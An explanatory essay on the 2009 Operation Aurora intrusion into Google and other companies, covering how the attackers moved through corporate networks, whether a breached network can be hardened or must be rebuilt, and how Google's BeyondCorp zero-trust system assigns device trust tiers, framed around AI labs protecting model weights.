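# Operation Aurora, Google's zero-trust redesign, and whether AI labs should rebuild or harden their networks

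## Corporate networks and the choices after a break-in

Operation Aurora was a 2009 hacking campaign in which intruders, working from China according to Google, broke into Google and many other companies. Google disclosed it in January 2010. It later moved its employees off a trusted office network and onto BeyondCorp, a system in which being on the office network doesn't by itself give anyone access. Companies that train advanced AI models now face a similar problem. Their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are among their most valuable property, and anyone who copies them has the model. If such a company suspects that intruders are already on its network, it can clean and strengthen that network or build a new one and move to it. Judging which is better, and whether Google did either, requires knowing how office networks work and what a break-in does to them.

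### An office network in 2009

A typical company in 2009 ran a private network that joined its desktops, laptops and servers, with a few connections to the internet. Each connection had a firewall, a device that passes or blocks traffic according to rules about its source and type. Staff working from home used a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted tunnel that put their laptops on the office network. The network included file servers for shared documents and repositories for the source code of the company's own software. It usually also had Active Directory, Microsoft's central directory of user accounts, groups and the computers the company manages. Other systems consult it when somebody logs on. The servers that run it, called domain controllers, each hold a copy of the same database. A complete installation is called a "forest".

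The reasoning behind this layout goes back to the early commercial internet. In *A Network Firewall*, Ranum (1992), who worked at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, ruled out connecting a private corporate network to the internet without a secure gateway between the two, and named source code among the things a computer company had to keep secret. Under this approach, known as the perimeter model, a company blocks outsiders at the edge of its network and largely trusts whatever is inside. An internal network run this way is a privileged network, because connecting to it gives users access to company services.

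Kindervag (2010), in *No More Chewy Centers*, a report for the research firm Forrester, recalled the industry's motto that a network should be like an M&M, crunchy outside and soft in the middle. He also noted that almost every firewall came with one port labelled "trusted" and another labelled "untrusted", so buyers had to accept that division to install one. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, compare the trusted zone to the area of an airport beyond the security checkpoint, where passengers, crew and airport employees mingle near the gates and are all considered trusted because they passed the same check.

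### From one laptop to the whole network

Suppose a company's saleswoman opens a web page that exploits a flaw in her browser and installs a small program. The firewall is little help, because it has to let web traffic and email through for the company to do business. Simmonds (2004), the head of information security at the chemical company ICI, complained about this in the talk *De-perimeterisation*. The program contacts the intruders' server over an ordinary web connection and waits for instructions. The intruders now have a foothold, meaning access they keep after the first break-in, whether through malware, stolen credentials or altered systems.

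From the laptop, the intruders can reach the same shared drives, internal websites and colleagues' machines as the saleswoman. Her colleagues will also probably trust a message from an insider more than one from a stranger, as Bellovin (2015) remarks in *After an Attack*, a lecture on recovering from break-ins. Last week a support technician logged on to the laptop to fix a printer problem, and his credentials are still in its memory. The intruders copy them and log on to a file server where the technician has administrator rights. There they find the credentials of somebody who administers the directory.

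Moving from the first compromised machine to others on the network is called lateral movement. Rose and colleagues describe it as unhindered once attackers are past the perimeter. That slightly overstates it, since the file server in the example required a password, but the attackers got past each obstacle using something they found on the previous machine.

Intruders who can administer the directory hold the control plane, the systems that issue identities and decide access. These include sign-on servers, device inventories and policy engines, but in a 2009 office the most important was Active Directory. Instead of breaking into the source repository, the intruders can add an account of their own to the developers' group and log in, and nothing in the repository distinguishes them from a developer.

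Microsoft's *Planning for Compromise*, which draws on the company's work with breached customers, suggests that the invented case is ordinary. In those breaches, attackers had usually obtained highly privileged accounts long before anyone detected them, and had used the accounts to take over the directory, servers, workstations and even connected non-Windows machines.

### Why nobody can prove that the intruders have gone

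If the company finds the malware on the laptop and wipes the disk, it still cannot know that the intruders have gone, because it has no list of every machine and account they touched. Logs cover only the events the company chose to record, for as long as it chose to keep them, and intruders with administrator rights can often delete entries. Kindervag found in 2010 that many security teams logged their internal traffic but hardly anyone inspected it, so an intruder's move from one office machine to another might leave only a log entry that nobody read.

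The starting date is uncertain too. Microsoft commonly found that the first breach had happened weeks, months or even years before the one the customer took to be the first. It cites Verizon's 2012 breach survey, in which 85 percent of breaches took weeks or more to discover and third parties discovered 92 percent of incidents. Those figures are old, and if anything they overstate how well defenders detect breaches, since the survey leaves out breaches that nobody has found.

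Looking harder may also fail because the tools for looking may run on the suspect machine. Bellovin describes a real attack that would have evaded Tripwire, a program that computes a checksum (a sort of fingerprint) for each file and compares it with a stored list to detect altered files. On a Linux system, intruders had loaded a module into the kernel, the core of the operating system, that intercepted every request to open a file. When the machine's first process opened the program that starts everything else, the module supplied the intruders' version, but it gave any other process the genuine file. Tripwire would therefore have computed the correct checksum while the machine was running hostile code.

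The owner can get around that trick by reading the disk from another machine, without trusting any software on the suspect computer, and comparing the files with checksums stored where the intruders could not reach them. This largely settles whether the files on that disk have been altered. It does not check firmware, the low-level software inside disks, keyboards and USB devices, which malware can also replace; Bellovin suggests that the owner may have to discard the hardware. It also does not check the other computers in the building, and he warns that the first infected machine an owner finds is almost certainly not the only one.

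The directory is harder still to repair, because intruders can change it without malware. An account they add to a group looks like any other member. Every domain controller copies the same database, so even if a company reinstalls all of them, the malicious entries will replicate back onto the fresh machines. Microsoft judges that an owner cannot restore such a directory to a completely trustworthy state without either a record of every change the attacker made or a known good backup. To know that a backup is good, the owner has to know when the intrusion began.

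As Microsoft says explicitly, a compromised workstation does not make its neighbours untrustworthy. A company that wipes an infected laptop and finds no further sign of intruders is probably right, most of the time, to consider the matter closed. But it can't be certain, because although it can find evidence that intruders are present, no test can prove that they are absent. The more of the control plane the intruders held, the less reliable a clean result is. Bellovin calls this missing knowledge "assurance", which he defines as knowing the actual security status of a system, as opposed to merely thinking that one has fixed it.

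### Three responses that are easy to confuse

"Rebuilding" a network after a breach can mean at least three courses of action, which solve different problems.

Hardening in place means cleaning and improving an existing environment while it stays in use. Administrators reinstall infected machines, reset passwords, patch software, remove privileges people do not need and put a firewall on each computer, so that a laptop in sales cannot open a connection to one in engineering. Everyone keeps working, and the improvements can reach every system. The weakness is that intruders the company has not found may still be inside while it makes the repairs. Microsoft also says its own hardening advice is more likely to be infeasible in older, larger and more complex environments.

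A fresh environment is a new one built apart from the old, into which the owner admits only checked material. Microsoft's version is the "pristine forest", a small new Active Directory installation that serves as a lifeboat for the most important users, systems and data while the old one carries on outside. Microsoft's *Summary of Best Practices* lists the move to such forests in the same table as patching and host firewalls, so the company evidently does not think of the two approaches as exclusive. It does set strict rules for the move:

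- The owner assumes that the old forest is compromised. The old forest may trust the new one, never the reverse.
- If intruders may have tampered with the old accounts, administrators create new ones instead of migrating them. An ordinary migration can carry along a hidden history of each user's former group memberships, and with it any privileges that intruders slipped in.
- Computers do not move. Administrators install new servers, install current applications on them and copy over only the data.
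- An application that nobody can update and freshly install stays behind.

The rules all reduce carry-over, the passage of a compromise from the old environment into the new one through code, data, credentials, hardware or people, but they do not eliminate it. Bellovin describes how intruders could plant an attack in a data file, which would let them back in when a flawed program on the clean machine reads the restored file. Microsoft considers it much easier to build a secure environment from the start than to secure an old one later, but because rebuilding an entire forest is a large undertaking, it recommends a small new environment rather than a full replacement.

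Under zero trust, the system checks the user, device and context of every request, and being on the company network doesn't grant access. Rose and colleagues advise companies to assume that an attacker is already present and to trust their own network no more than anyone else's. In the airport analogy, the checkpoint moves from the terminal entrance to each gate. Had the invented company worked this way, plugging in the saleswoman's laptop at the office would have given it no extra access, and moving from it to the file server would have required an approved device as well as a stolen password. The intruders would still have had access to whatever she was allowed to see.

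Zero trust can go with either of the other two responses. A company can introduce it on its existing network, one business process at a time, or design it into a new environment. Rose and colleagues think building a new environment is rarely viable for an organisation that already has a network, and they expect most to run a mixture of old and new for an indefinite period. Their guide gives general advice on modernisation, though, and was not written for an owner who has reason to think that intruders control the directory. They also note that even when an agency builds something new, its success depends on how far it relies on existing resources such as identity management. If the new access checks take their list of users from a directory that intruders have altered, the intruders can pass the checks. The fact that a company adopted zero trust, as Google did, therefore does not show whether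 it hardened its old environment or built a new one.

### Doubts about the perimeter before Aurora

Criticism of the perimeter model was several years old when Google disclosed the intrusion. iTnews' *Cautious welcome for new user forum* reported that ten large Europe-based corporations, including BP, ICI, the BBC and the British Post Office, had set up the Jericho Forum in late January 2004. By May, Simmonds was presenting the Forum's case at the Black Hat security conference. He argued that border security was obsolete and the M&M model unsustainable, because one PC infected with a worm such as Blaster was enough to defeat it from the inside. The Forum called its alternative "de-perimeterisation".

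The Jericho Forum's motive was mainly commercial. Its statement of purpose, *Visioning White Paper* (Bleech, 2005), criticised security organised as concentric walls around a private network, chiefly because the walls hindered outsourcing, online trade and work with partners over cheap public networks. The Forum's commandments, as revised in May 2007, accepted that boundary firewalls could continue to provide basic protection, but called for individual systems and data to protect themselves and for every device to keep to its security policy on an untrusted network.

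Many people were unconvinced. An analyst at the research firm Securosis called de-perimeterisation silly, arguing that the perimeter was changing but clearly not disappearing. The Forum was partly to blame for such criticism. Simmonds denied in his slides that the idea meant removing firewalls, but a few slides later listed "No perimeter" as the third of four phases.

Kindervag's report followed on 14 September 2010, eight months after Google's disclosure, and credited the Jericho Forum in an endnote. *15 Years of Zero Trust* (2025), from ISC2, a professional body for security staff, treats the report as the generally accepted origin of the term, while Forrester's *A Look Back At Zero Trust* dates the concept to 2009. Kindervag asked companies to secure access to every resource regardless of location, give users only the access their jobs require, and inspect and log all traffic, including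 internal traffic.

Kindervag's main example was an insider, Philip Cummings, a help-desk worker at a software supplier. Cummings had the passwords that the supplier's clients used with three credit bureaus, and he sold access to a crime ring. The thefts continued for two years after he left the job and reached about 30,000 identities before a customer of one of the bureaus noticed. Kindervag called the zero-trust model incremental and suggested that readers begin by discussing how to add its core concepts to their existing networks.

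## The 2009 intrusion into Google and other companies

Google detected the intrusion in mid-December 2009 and disclosed it on 12 January 2010. In *A new approach to China* (2010), David Drummond, Google's chief legal officer, wrote that a "highly sophisticated and targeted attack" on the company's corporate infrastructure had originated in China and that the intruders had stolen intellectual property. He also announced that Google would stop censoring its Chinese search results, even if that meant closing its Chinese site.

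Drummond gave almost no technical detail. Most of what outsiders learned in the following months came from security firms that had examined the malware or worked for other victims, and from one unnamed person who talked to the New York Times.

### From an instant message to the source code

According to Markoff's *Cyberattack on Google Said to Hit Password System* (2010), that person had direct knowledge of the investigation. In this account, the theft began with an instant message to a Google employee in China. The employee clicked on a link to a malicious website, which gave the intruders access to the employee's computer. IEEE Spectrum's *Attack on Google In January Supposedly Targeted Critical Password System* quotes a version of Markoff's article in which the employee was using Microsoft's Messenger program.

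Websites of this kind exploited a flaw in Internet Explorer that Microsoft had not yet patched, catalogued as CVE-2010-0249. CIRCL's *CVE-2010-0249* (2010) classes it as a "use-after-free" vulnerability. A browser keeps an object in memory for each element of a web page, such as an image or a paragraph, and finds it through a pointer, which is a memory address. Internet Explorer could delete an object and later follow a leftover pointer to it. To exploit such a flaw, a script on the page typically fills the freed memory with the attackers' data, so that the browser runs their code.

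Some users were protected even without a patch. According to McAfee's *More Details on "Operation Aurora"*, the only known exploit failed against Data Execution Prevention, a Windows feature that stops the processor from running code in memory meant for data. The feature was on by default in Internet Explorer 8 but optional in version 7. Microsoft warned customers in *Vulnerability in Internet Explorer Could Allow Remote Code Execution* (2010), two days after Google's disclosure. It released the patch on 21 January (Microsoft, 2010), about five weeks after Google detected the intrusion.

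Once the exploit had worked, it downloaded a program that installed Hydraq, a remote-access Trojan that started with the computer and contacted the attackers' server for instructions. Symantec (2010) found that Hydraq let its operators read, copy, change and delete files, download and run further programs, watch the user's screen live, and clear the system's event logs. Symantec considered it a standard back door, with no special tricks to hinder analysis. The campaign is called Aurora because analysts found that word in the attackers' file paths, which the compiler had left in some of the malware.

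Markoff's source said the intruders used the employee's computer to reach those of a critical group of software developers at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, and eventually took control of a repository the team used. The intruders seemed to know the developers' names and may have found particular people through Moma, an internal directory with details of each employee's work. Markoff mentions "sophisticated techniques" for getting from the developers' computers into the repositories but does not describe them.

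The intruders sent the stolen code to computers owned by Rackspace, a web-hosting company in Texas, and Markoff could not trace it further. In February the journalist Kim Zetter had written that stolen data went to addresses in Taiwan (excerpted in Dissent, 2010, *Report Details Hacks Targeting Google, Others*). Both accounts may be right, since intruders often relay data through several machines and Zetter was describing the wider campaign.

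### The attack pattern at several victims

iSEC Partners, a security consultancy, investigated the attacks with several victims. On 17 February 2010 one of its partners, Stamos (2010), in *"Aurora" Response Recommendations*, set out the pattern that the attacks generally followed:

1. The attacker tricks somebody, often in an overseas office, into visiting a malicious website.
2. The website uses a browser vulnerability to load custom malware onto that person's machine.
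3. The malware contacts a control server, which probably has a dynamic DNS address (a name that its owner can quickly point at a different machine).
4. The attacker gains greater privileges on the corporate Windows network, using credentials stored on the machine or those of a local administrator.
5. The attacker tries to get the password database from an Active Directory server, in order to crack the passwords there or elsewhere.
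6. The attacker uses cracked credentials to connect through the company's VPN, or creates a fake user on the VPN server.
7. The last step varies. The attacker may steal administrators' credentials to reach production systems, take source code from a repository, access data the victim hosts, or search internal websites for valuable intellectual property.

According to Stamos, the attackers managed the fifth step by leaving software running on a machine they controlled until a domain administrator, who has power over the directory, used a credential there. The software captured a hash of the administrator's password, a scrambled form that Windows uses in place of the password. With that hash, the attackers could copy the entire Active Directory database and crack the passwords on their own computers, where the victim could not see this happening.

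The list combines several companies' experiences. Markoff's account of Google matches the beginning of the list, with an employee overseas and a malicious link, and the end, with a source repository. But neither Google nor Markoff says whether the intruders took Google's directory or gave themselves VPN access. This would be useful to know because those middle steps give an attacker the control plane.

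The sixth step also meant that disabling the malware did not necessarily shut the intruders out. By the time Symantec published its analysis, Hydraq's control servers were offline, and Symantec described the remaining copies as effectively neutralised. They probably were, but Stamos had evidence that the attackers preferred to come back through "legitimate" VPN connections and did not always rely on their malware. Intruders still had a foothold in a company whose VPN server listed a fake employee, even if its computers were no longer infected.

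### The hardening advice of 2010

Stamos addressed his recommendations to organisations that had found no sign of infection and invited known victims to contact iSEC for a more aggressive plan. Nearly everything he proposed was a way to harden an existing network.

Stamos wrote that the most effective way to track these attackers had been to monitor internal DNS queries. DNS translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Each time the malware tried to reach its control server, the infected computer had to look up the server's address, usually through the company's own DNS server. The attackers could change the address faster than investigators could block it, but the lookup still revealed the infected machine. Stamos therefore told companies to log all DNS queries and replies, search for dynamic DNS names, and investigate machines that queried them repeatedly.

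He also wanted companies to inspect traffic inside the firewall, send web browsing through proxies that kept long records, and collect logs from servers, domain controllers and internal websites in one place. For VPNs, he recommended audits to find unexpected users and controls to stop an attacker with a few stolen accounts from granting himself remote access.

His advice on Active Directory was the most detailed:

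- Administrators of the directory should log in only with smartcards, because thieves can copy a password more easily than a physical card.
- Computers should not share a local administrator password. Many companies installed all their machines from one master copy, so a password stolen from one could open the rest.
- Automated tools that log in to every machine, for example to check for patches, should not use a domain administrator's account. An attacker on one of those machines could capture the credentials.
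- Companies should look for accounts with unusual permissions, such as a new user in the group that runs backups.
- Overseas offices should have read-only domain controllers, or even a separate forest linked to the main one by a two-way trust.

That last arrangement looks a little like Microsoft's pristine forest, but Microsoft does not allow the new forest to trust the old one. Stamos instead wanted to contain infections, which he thought were likely to start in overseas offices, without interrupting anyone's work. He was not assuming that attackers already controlled the main directory.

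Much of this was ordinary good practice, and Stamos acknowledged that none of the attackers' techniques was especially new. All the victims iSEC had worked with already ran antivirus software across the company, but it had not stopped the first infection or kept the attackers from gaining more privileges later. The new measures would also be hard to carry out. The logs would be useless without staff to read them, and Stamos doubted that even most Fortune 500 companies could assemble a team with the range of skills needed. He thought small and medium-sized companies were very unlikely to manage alone.

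He also argued that companies had concentrated on protecting their public websites and production systems, while attackers had learned to go after employees. Internal networks were harder to secure, he said, and security teams would have to focus on "designing trustworthy corporate IT environments". His plan kept the privileged network but would have made its inside much easier to watch and harder to move around in.

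### What the intruders took from Google

Three accounts of Google's losses have come out, each from a different kind of source.

Google's own description of the intrusion is the most limited. Drummond did not say what intellectual property the attackers stole. He wrote that a primary goal of the attackers was to get into the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists, and that Google believed they had failed. They appeared to have accessed only two accounts, where they saw subject lines and details such as the creation date, but not the content of any email.

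Google also discovered that third parties had routinely accessed the accounts of dozens of other Gmail users who campaigned for human rights in China. Drummond treated this as separate from the attack on Google, since the likely cause was phishing or malware on the users' own computers. Helft and Markoff (2010) interviewed one of these users, Tenzin Seldon, a Tibetan activist and Stanford student, for *In Rebuke of China, Focus Falls on Cybersecurity*. Google confirmed that somebody had entered her account but found no malware on her laptop.

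The second account is Markoff's, from April 2010. His source said that the intellectual property included the source code of Gaia, the program that let users and employees sign in once to use a range of Google services. The raid on Gaia had taken less than two days in December. The intruders did not appear to have stolen Gmail users' passwords. Google declined to comment on the new details.

A sign-on system belongs to the control plane, so Gaia was among the most sensitive code Google had. Someone who steals the code cannot use it to log in or control the system, but can study it for flaws that Google's engineers have missed and exploit one later. George Kurtz, the chief technology officer of the antivirus company McAfee, told Markoff that a repository was especially valuable to intruders because it could show them bugs before the owner had patched them.

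Google could not undo this by reinstalling computers. IEEE Spectrum pointed out that some risk would remain unless Google completely rewrote Gaia, which it called very unlikely. Markoff reported that Google had kept Gaia in service while tightening security in its data centres and on the links between its services and users' computers. Google also announced a new layer of encryption for Gmail hours after disclosing the intrusion. So, at least in the first few months, Google was improving systems that stayed in use.

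The third account appeared in May 2013. In a Washington Post report carried by The Japan Times (2013), current and former US officials said the intruders had also gained access to a database with years of information about targets of American surveillance. It included information about court orders, some of which could have revealed which Gmail users the authorities suspected of being Chinese agents. The intruders apparently wanted to discover which Chinese intelligence operatives in the United States were being watched, presumably so that Beijing could warn or withdraw them. It was unclear how much they learned. The Verge's *Chinese hacker gmail breach exposed thousands of court orders*, a summary of the Post's report, adds that many of the orders came from police departments and some from foreign-intelligence cases.

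These three lists of losses are compatible, because the same intruders could have taken source code, looked at two mailboxes and searched a database. The accounts differ over what the intruders wanted. Google emphasised the activists' email, Markoff's source described a raid on particular developers, and the officials described counterintelligence. Drummond wrote "a primary goal", which allows for others. But if the officials were right, Google's public statement omitted what may have been the most useful discovery for a foreign intelligence service. Secrecy rules on surveillance orders might explain the omission, but that is a guess.

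The evidence is also stronger for some accounts than for others. Google itself reported the theft of intellectual property and had little reason to invent it. The claim that Gaia was stolen comes from one anonymous person, but that person gave specific details and Google did not deny them. The claim that the intruders reached the surveillance database comes from several anonymous officials who spoke more than three years later, and the published details do not include how the intruders got there from an office computer. The Gaia theft therefore seems probable, and the database breach seems plausible but less well established.

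### Whether the intruders altered any code

An intruder who can read code through a developer's account can often change it too, for instance by adding a few lines that accept a secret second password. The repository would record the lines as the developer's work, and the company would distribute them in its next release. Markoff reported a fear that the intruders might have meant to insert a back door into Gaia, which Google would then install in dozens of its data centres. Independent specialists told him that this would have been remarkably difficult, particularly once Google knew about the theft.

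Kurtz raised the same danger for the other victims in March 2010. He said the attackers had often targeted source code management systems, which store a company's code and track changes to it, and had stolen code from several companies. Silicon UK reported that he believed they could also have changed code without the owners noticing, but that investigators had found no evidence of this.

McAfee illustrated the weakness by examining Perforce, a source code management system that Google used. According to CIO, its researchers found that Perforce sent passwords across the network unencrypted, let anonymous users create accounts, and ran with more privileges than it needed. Kurtz complained that most companies did little to protect their source code and kept few logs of what happened to it. A paper by a Google employee described a single Perforce server with about 600 gigabytes of data and 8,000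 engineers with access.

Perforce (2010) replied on 4 March, the day after McAfee published its white paper. It said that McAfee had tested the free trial version, which Perforce distributed with security turned off, and had not established that the flaws played any part in the attacks. It added that its product could not be expected to stop attackers who had already broken into a network and were posing as legitimate users. Perforce had an interest in this defence, but Stamos, who had worked with victims, told CIO much the same thing. He said the intruders did not need to break into the repositories because they controlled engineers' computers that already had access.

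CNCF's *Operation Aurora*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on software suppliers, concludes that the attackers "most likely" exploited the flaws in Perforce, but it offers no evidence. Stamos's explanation is more convincing. He thought that patching Perforce would have done little for the victims, and that the bigger problem was that most engineers could reach far more code than their work required. The intruders could therefore reach a great deal of code from a few compromised computers.

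Nobody appears to have published evidence that the intruders altered code at Google or any other victim. Companies that kept few logs would have had trouble finding an alteration, so the lack of evidence is less reassuring than it sounds. Google was better placed than most to find one, since it discovered the theft quickly and knew which team the intruders had targeted.

A fresh environment also helps less when a company can't be sure its source code is unaltered, because it has to bring its own software along, including any hidden changes. To keep those changes out, it has to check the code or control how code is built into running software, as Google later did.

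### How many companies, and since when

Estimates of the number of victims range from about twenty to more than a hundred, partly because people were counting different things.

| Figure | Who gave it, in 2010 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| At least 20, besides Google | Google, 12 January | Large companies "similarly targeted" |
| At least 34 | Independent researchers quoted by Helft and Markoff, 14 January | Corporations targeted in attacks from China |
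| More than 30, besides Google | Stamos, 17 February | Companies that Google had notified of infection by the malware |
| At least 30, perhaps 100 | Kurtz, quoted by Silicon UK, March | Companies whose defences the attackers had broken through |
| More than 100 | Stamos, 17 February | Companies that attackers may have targeted |

Google's figure was a minimum from an investigation still in progress, so it is consistent with the estimate of 34 made two days later. The figure of more than a hundred is less certain, and Stamos himself warned that it was hard to tell how closely those attackers were related to the ones who hit Google. A few dozen companies is probably the best estimate for the campaign that included Google.

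The lists of named victims are also uncertain. Adobe announced that it had been attacked, but did not know whether the attack was connected to the one on Google. A person familiar with the matter told Helft and Markoff that Yahoo did not think it had been hit by the same attack, yet CNCF lists Yahoo as a victim. CNCF also lists Rackspace, whose computers the intruders used to receive Google's code. Most of the companies said nothing publicly, so outsiders could not check the lists.

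The campaign's starting date depends on what one counts as part of it. The earliest clue comes from Sophos' *Operation Aurora*, an analysis by Joe Stewart of the security firm SecureWorks. He found parts of the code with compiler date stamps from May 2006, although the known samples of Hydraq itself were no older than 2009. Such stamps suggest when programmers worked on the software, but not when anybody first used it against a company.

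Evidence of actual attacks begins in July 2009. That month, Symantec saw an earlier version of Hydraq, delivered in a PDF that exploited a flaw in Adobe's software. *Google Attack Performed by 'Amateur' Botnet* (Prince, 2010) reported that Damballa, a company that tracked networks of infected computers, also traced the operation to July. The earliest control domain Damballa identified dated from 13 July and then went dormant, according to Silicon UK. By mid-December, infected systems had appeared in at least seven countries.

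Other researchers may have been studying something slightly different. In Threatpost's *Remember Aurora–and Other Botnets*, Damballa complained that the label "Aurora" had since narrowed to just one of the attacks originally discussed. This narrower version, which Damballa called "Aurora Lite", had fewer victims and looked more sophisticated. The change may help explain why some sources describe Google's attackers as highly skilled and others call them amateurs, though Symantec's low opinion of Hydraq suggests that the disagreement was not entirely about labels.

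These dates don't establish when the intruders first entered Google. Markoff's "less than two days" refers to the attack on Gaia, and he does not say when the employee in China received the message. At another prominent Silicon Valley company, investigators found signs of intrusions going back more than two years. The public evidence doesn't rule out earlier access to Google's network, though Google may well have caught its intruders early.

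### The case for Chinese state involvement

Drummond wrote that the attack originated from China but did not say that the Chinese government had ordered it. He encouraged readers to draw that conclusion by presenting the attack alongside censorship and the surveillance of activists. Computerworld reported that Google's executives admitted they had no proof.

The technical evidence pointed to China but did not identify a sponsor. Stewart noted that some control servers had Chinese addresses, and Markoff reported that investigators had traced the attacks to computers at two campuses in China. Neither fact shows who carried out the attacks, because attackers can route their traffic through compromised machines in another country. The investigators Markoff cited acknowledged that the true origin might have been concealed.

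Stewart thought Hydraq's code contained better evidence of its origin. The program checked for errors in its data with a cyclic redundancy check, a short calculation whose result changes if the data changes. Programs usually speed up this calculation with a table of 256 constants, but Hydraq's table had only 16. When Stewart searched for matching source code, he found it in a Chinese-language paper about small processors, and almost every relevant search result was Chinese. He concluded that Hydraq's author probably read Chinese and worked in China, but stressed that there was no "hard evidence" of government involvement.

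Goodin (2010) soon weakened this clue by reporting in *'Aurora' code circulated for years on English sites* that the same algorithm had appeared for years in English-language books and on English-language websites, so a programmer anywhere could have copied it. Kevin Mandia, whose firm Mandiant investigated many similar break-ins, said in Dark Reading's *Researchers find 'markers' associated with authors of Aurora malware* that he did not know whether the Chinese government was involved. But he had noticed that companies working on mergers and acquisitions in China tended to become targets.

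Symantec researchers O'Gorman and McDonald later tried to identify the group by following its tools. *The Elderwood Project* connected Hydraq with a series of attacks up to 2012, partly because a later Trojan disguised its code in the same way. They attributed the use of eight previously unknown vulnerabilities to the group, though they had not conclusively tied the 2011 attacks to those of 2012. The group mainly targeted suppliers to the defence industry, followed by human rights organisations, and many of the websites it compromised dealt with China, Taiwan or Hong Kong. O'Gorman and McDonald judged that only a large criminal organisation, state-backed attackers or a state could have paid for work on that scale.

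The choice of targets is the best reason to favour the state explanation. A criminal gang could sell source code, but it would have less use for the subject lines in an activist's mailbox or the names of Chinese agents under American surveillance. If the officials of 2013 described the database correctly, the Chinese government had an unusually direct interest in it. That makes state direction or support more likely than not, but this is still an inference from motive, and the strongest evidence for it, the description of the database, comes from unnamed officials.

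## How BeyondCorp decides who gets access

Google described BeyondCorp in a series of articles in *;login:*, a magazine of the computing association USENIX. The first, *BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014), announced that Google was removing the need for a privileged internal network and moving its corporate applications to the internet. The Greater China branch of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published a translated collection of the articles, *谷歌 BeyondCorp 系列论文合集* (CSA 大中华区, 2019).

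Ward and Beyer wrote that Google's experience had proved the perimeter model wrong, but did not mention the 2009 intrusion. They advised building internal applications as if the office network were as dangerous as the public internet. An engineer in the office therefore goes through the same checks as one in a café.

### Identifying the device and the user

Only managed devices, which Google buys and administers, can use corporate applications. Google tracks these devices throughout their working lives in a device inventory. It already had several inventory databases, so it built another to merge their records.

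Each managed laptop or desktop has a device certificate, a digital identity document signed by a certificate authority. The certificate matches a secret key on the machine, and when the machine connects, it proves that it holds the key without revealing it. Google issues a certificate only if the device's inventory record exists and is correct. Ideally the key sits in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that can use the key but is built not to release it, so a thief can't get it by copying the disk. Phones don't need certificates, because Google relies on an identifier supplied by the phone's operating system or management software.

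At first, BeyondCorp trusted any device with a valid certificate. Google (2019) wrote on its security blog that it originally gave certificates only to trusted devices, which had to requalify at set intervals, and that this greatly simplified matters. But a laptop can miss an important patch the day after it receives a certificate. In the later design, the certificate only identifies the device, and the system checks the inventory for the device's current condition.

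Google keeps a database of users and the groups they belong to, and updates it from the personnel department's systems when somebody joins, changes roles or leaves. Users log in through single sign-on, a central service that requires two factors, typically a password and something the user has, such as a security key. The service then issues a short-lived token, a piece of data that identifies the user to other systems.

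### The office network and the access proxy

In Google's offices, laptops connect to what Ward and Beyer call an unprivileged network. From there, a laptop can reach the internet, a few basic services such as DNS, and the management systems that keep its software up to date. Strict rules control traffic between this network and the rest of Google's network.

When somebody plugs in a laptop or joins the office Wi-Fi, a network login server (RADIUS) checks the laptop's device certificate. A laptop with a valid certificate joins the unprivileged network, which gives it little more access than a café's Wi-Fi would. Unknown and unmanaged machines go to a guest network or to a "remediation" network with very limited access.

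The laptop can reach an internal application only through the access proxy. Each application has a public internet name that leads to the proxy, which encrypts the traffic, checks the request and passes it on if the checks succeed. *BeyondCorp Part III* (Cittadini, Spear and colleagues, 2016) reports that Google built the proxy by extending the front-end servers that already handled encryption and spread the load for its web applications. Connecting every application separately to the system that evaluates devices would have slowed the launch of new products.

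The proxy enforces broad rules, and each application can add finer ones, such as which users may modify a particular document. The proxy removes the user's credentials before forwarding a request so that the application cannot reuse them to make its own requests through the proxy. The proxy and the application also authenticate each other, because the application relies on the proxy for most of the access decision and must verify that each request came from it.

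Some programs, such as SSH, which engineers use to control remote machines, do not use web protocols. Google wraps their traffic in an encrypted web connection so that the proxy can identify the device, which SSH cannot do itself, and apply the same rules.

The access control engine allows or denies each request. Its rules can refer to the user, the user's groups, the device certificate, the device's record in the inventory and, if necessary, the location. Some rules apply everywhere, such as one that blocks devices at a low trust tier from submitting source code. Others apply to a single application, such as one that lets a particular group of contractors use it. As in a traditional firewall, the first rule that matches a request determines the outcome.

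Central rules are also quick to change. In response to a newly discovered, exploitable flaw in plugins shipped with the Chrome browser, Google added a rule that sent anyone with an outdated version to a page of update instructions. Cittadini and colleagues report that the rule took effect across the company within 30 minutes.

### How Google computes a trust tier

Google assigns each device a trust tier based on the device's recorded state. Every resource, whether an application, a database or a laboratory network, has a minimum tier, and only devices at that tier or higher can reach it. *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) gives the fullest account of how Google calculates the tiers.

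The calculation uses two types of data. Programs collect observed data, such as the operating system version, the installed software, the results of the last security scan and the time the device last updated its policies from Active Directory. IT staff enter prescribed data by hand, including the device's owner, the people allowed to use it and any special networks it may join. By 2016, the inventory service had taken in billions of changes from more than 15 sources, typically about three million a day, totaling over 80 terabytes.

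The service first converts all this into a common format, then has to work out which records describe the same machine. The purchasing system may list a laptop by its asset number, the disk-encryption system by its hard drive's serial number, the certificate authority by its certificate's fingerprint, and the network by the address of its network card. The service may be unable to connect these records until a program on the laptop reports several of the identifiers together. Repairs make the matching harder, because technicians replace drives and motherboards or swap them between machines.

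Once the records are joined, a component called the trust inferer examines dozens of fields and sets the highest tier the device can use. Osborn and colleagues say that for a high tier Google might require at least that:

- the device is encrypted;
- all its management and configuration programs run successfully;
- it has the latest security patches for its operating system;
- the data from all sources are consistent.

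The BeyondCorp papers do not give the number of tiers or the complete rules, so an outsider could not work out a particular laptop's tier. The example suggests that a device must meet every condition to reach a high tier, so strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another.

The inferer reassesses a device when its data change or when the device fails to send expected updates. Because Google computes tiers in advance, it can act before a device requests access. It once denied access to every device that might have been vulnerable to Stagefright, an Android flaw, including devices not in use. A new tier usually reaches the proxy and other gateways in less than a second, but the inventory may take several minutes to register the underlying change if it has to poll a source periodically.

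A higher tier also places more demands on the user. Google checks more often that the user of a highly trusted device is present, and the device's credentials expire sooner. The device may also have to install operating system updates within a few working days, while devices on lower tiers get somewhat longer. Osborn and colleagues therefore recommend giving a device no higher a tier than its user's work requires.

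Staff can make exceptions that override the normal result. They might block a device immediately because scanners cannot yet detect a new flaw, or let an untrusted device join a laboratory network. According to Google (2019), users can manage some exceptions to device policies themselves, while others need approval or affect the device's trust level.

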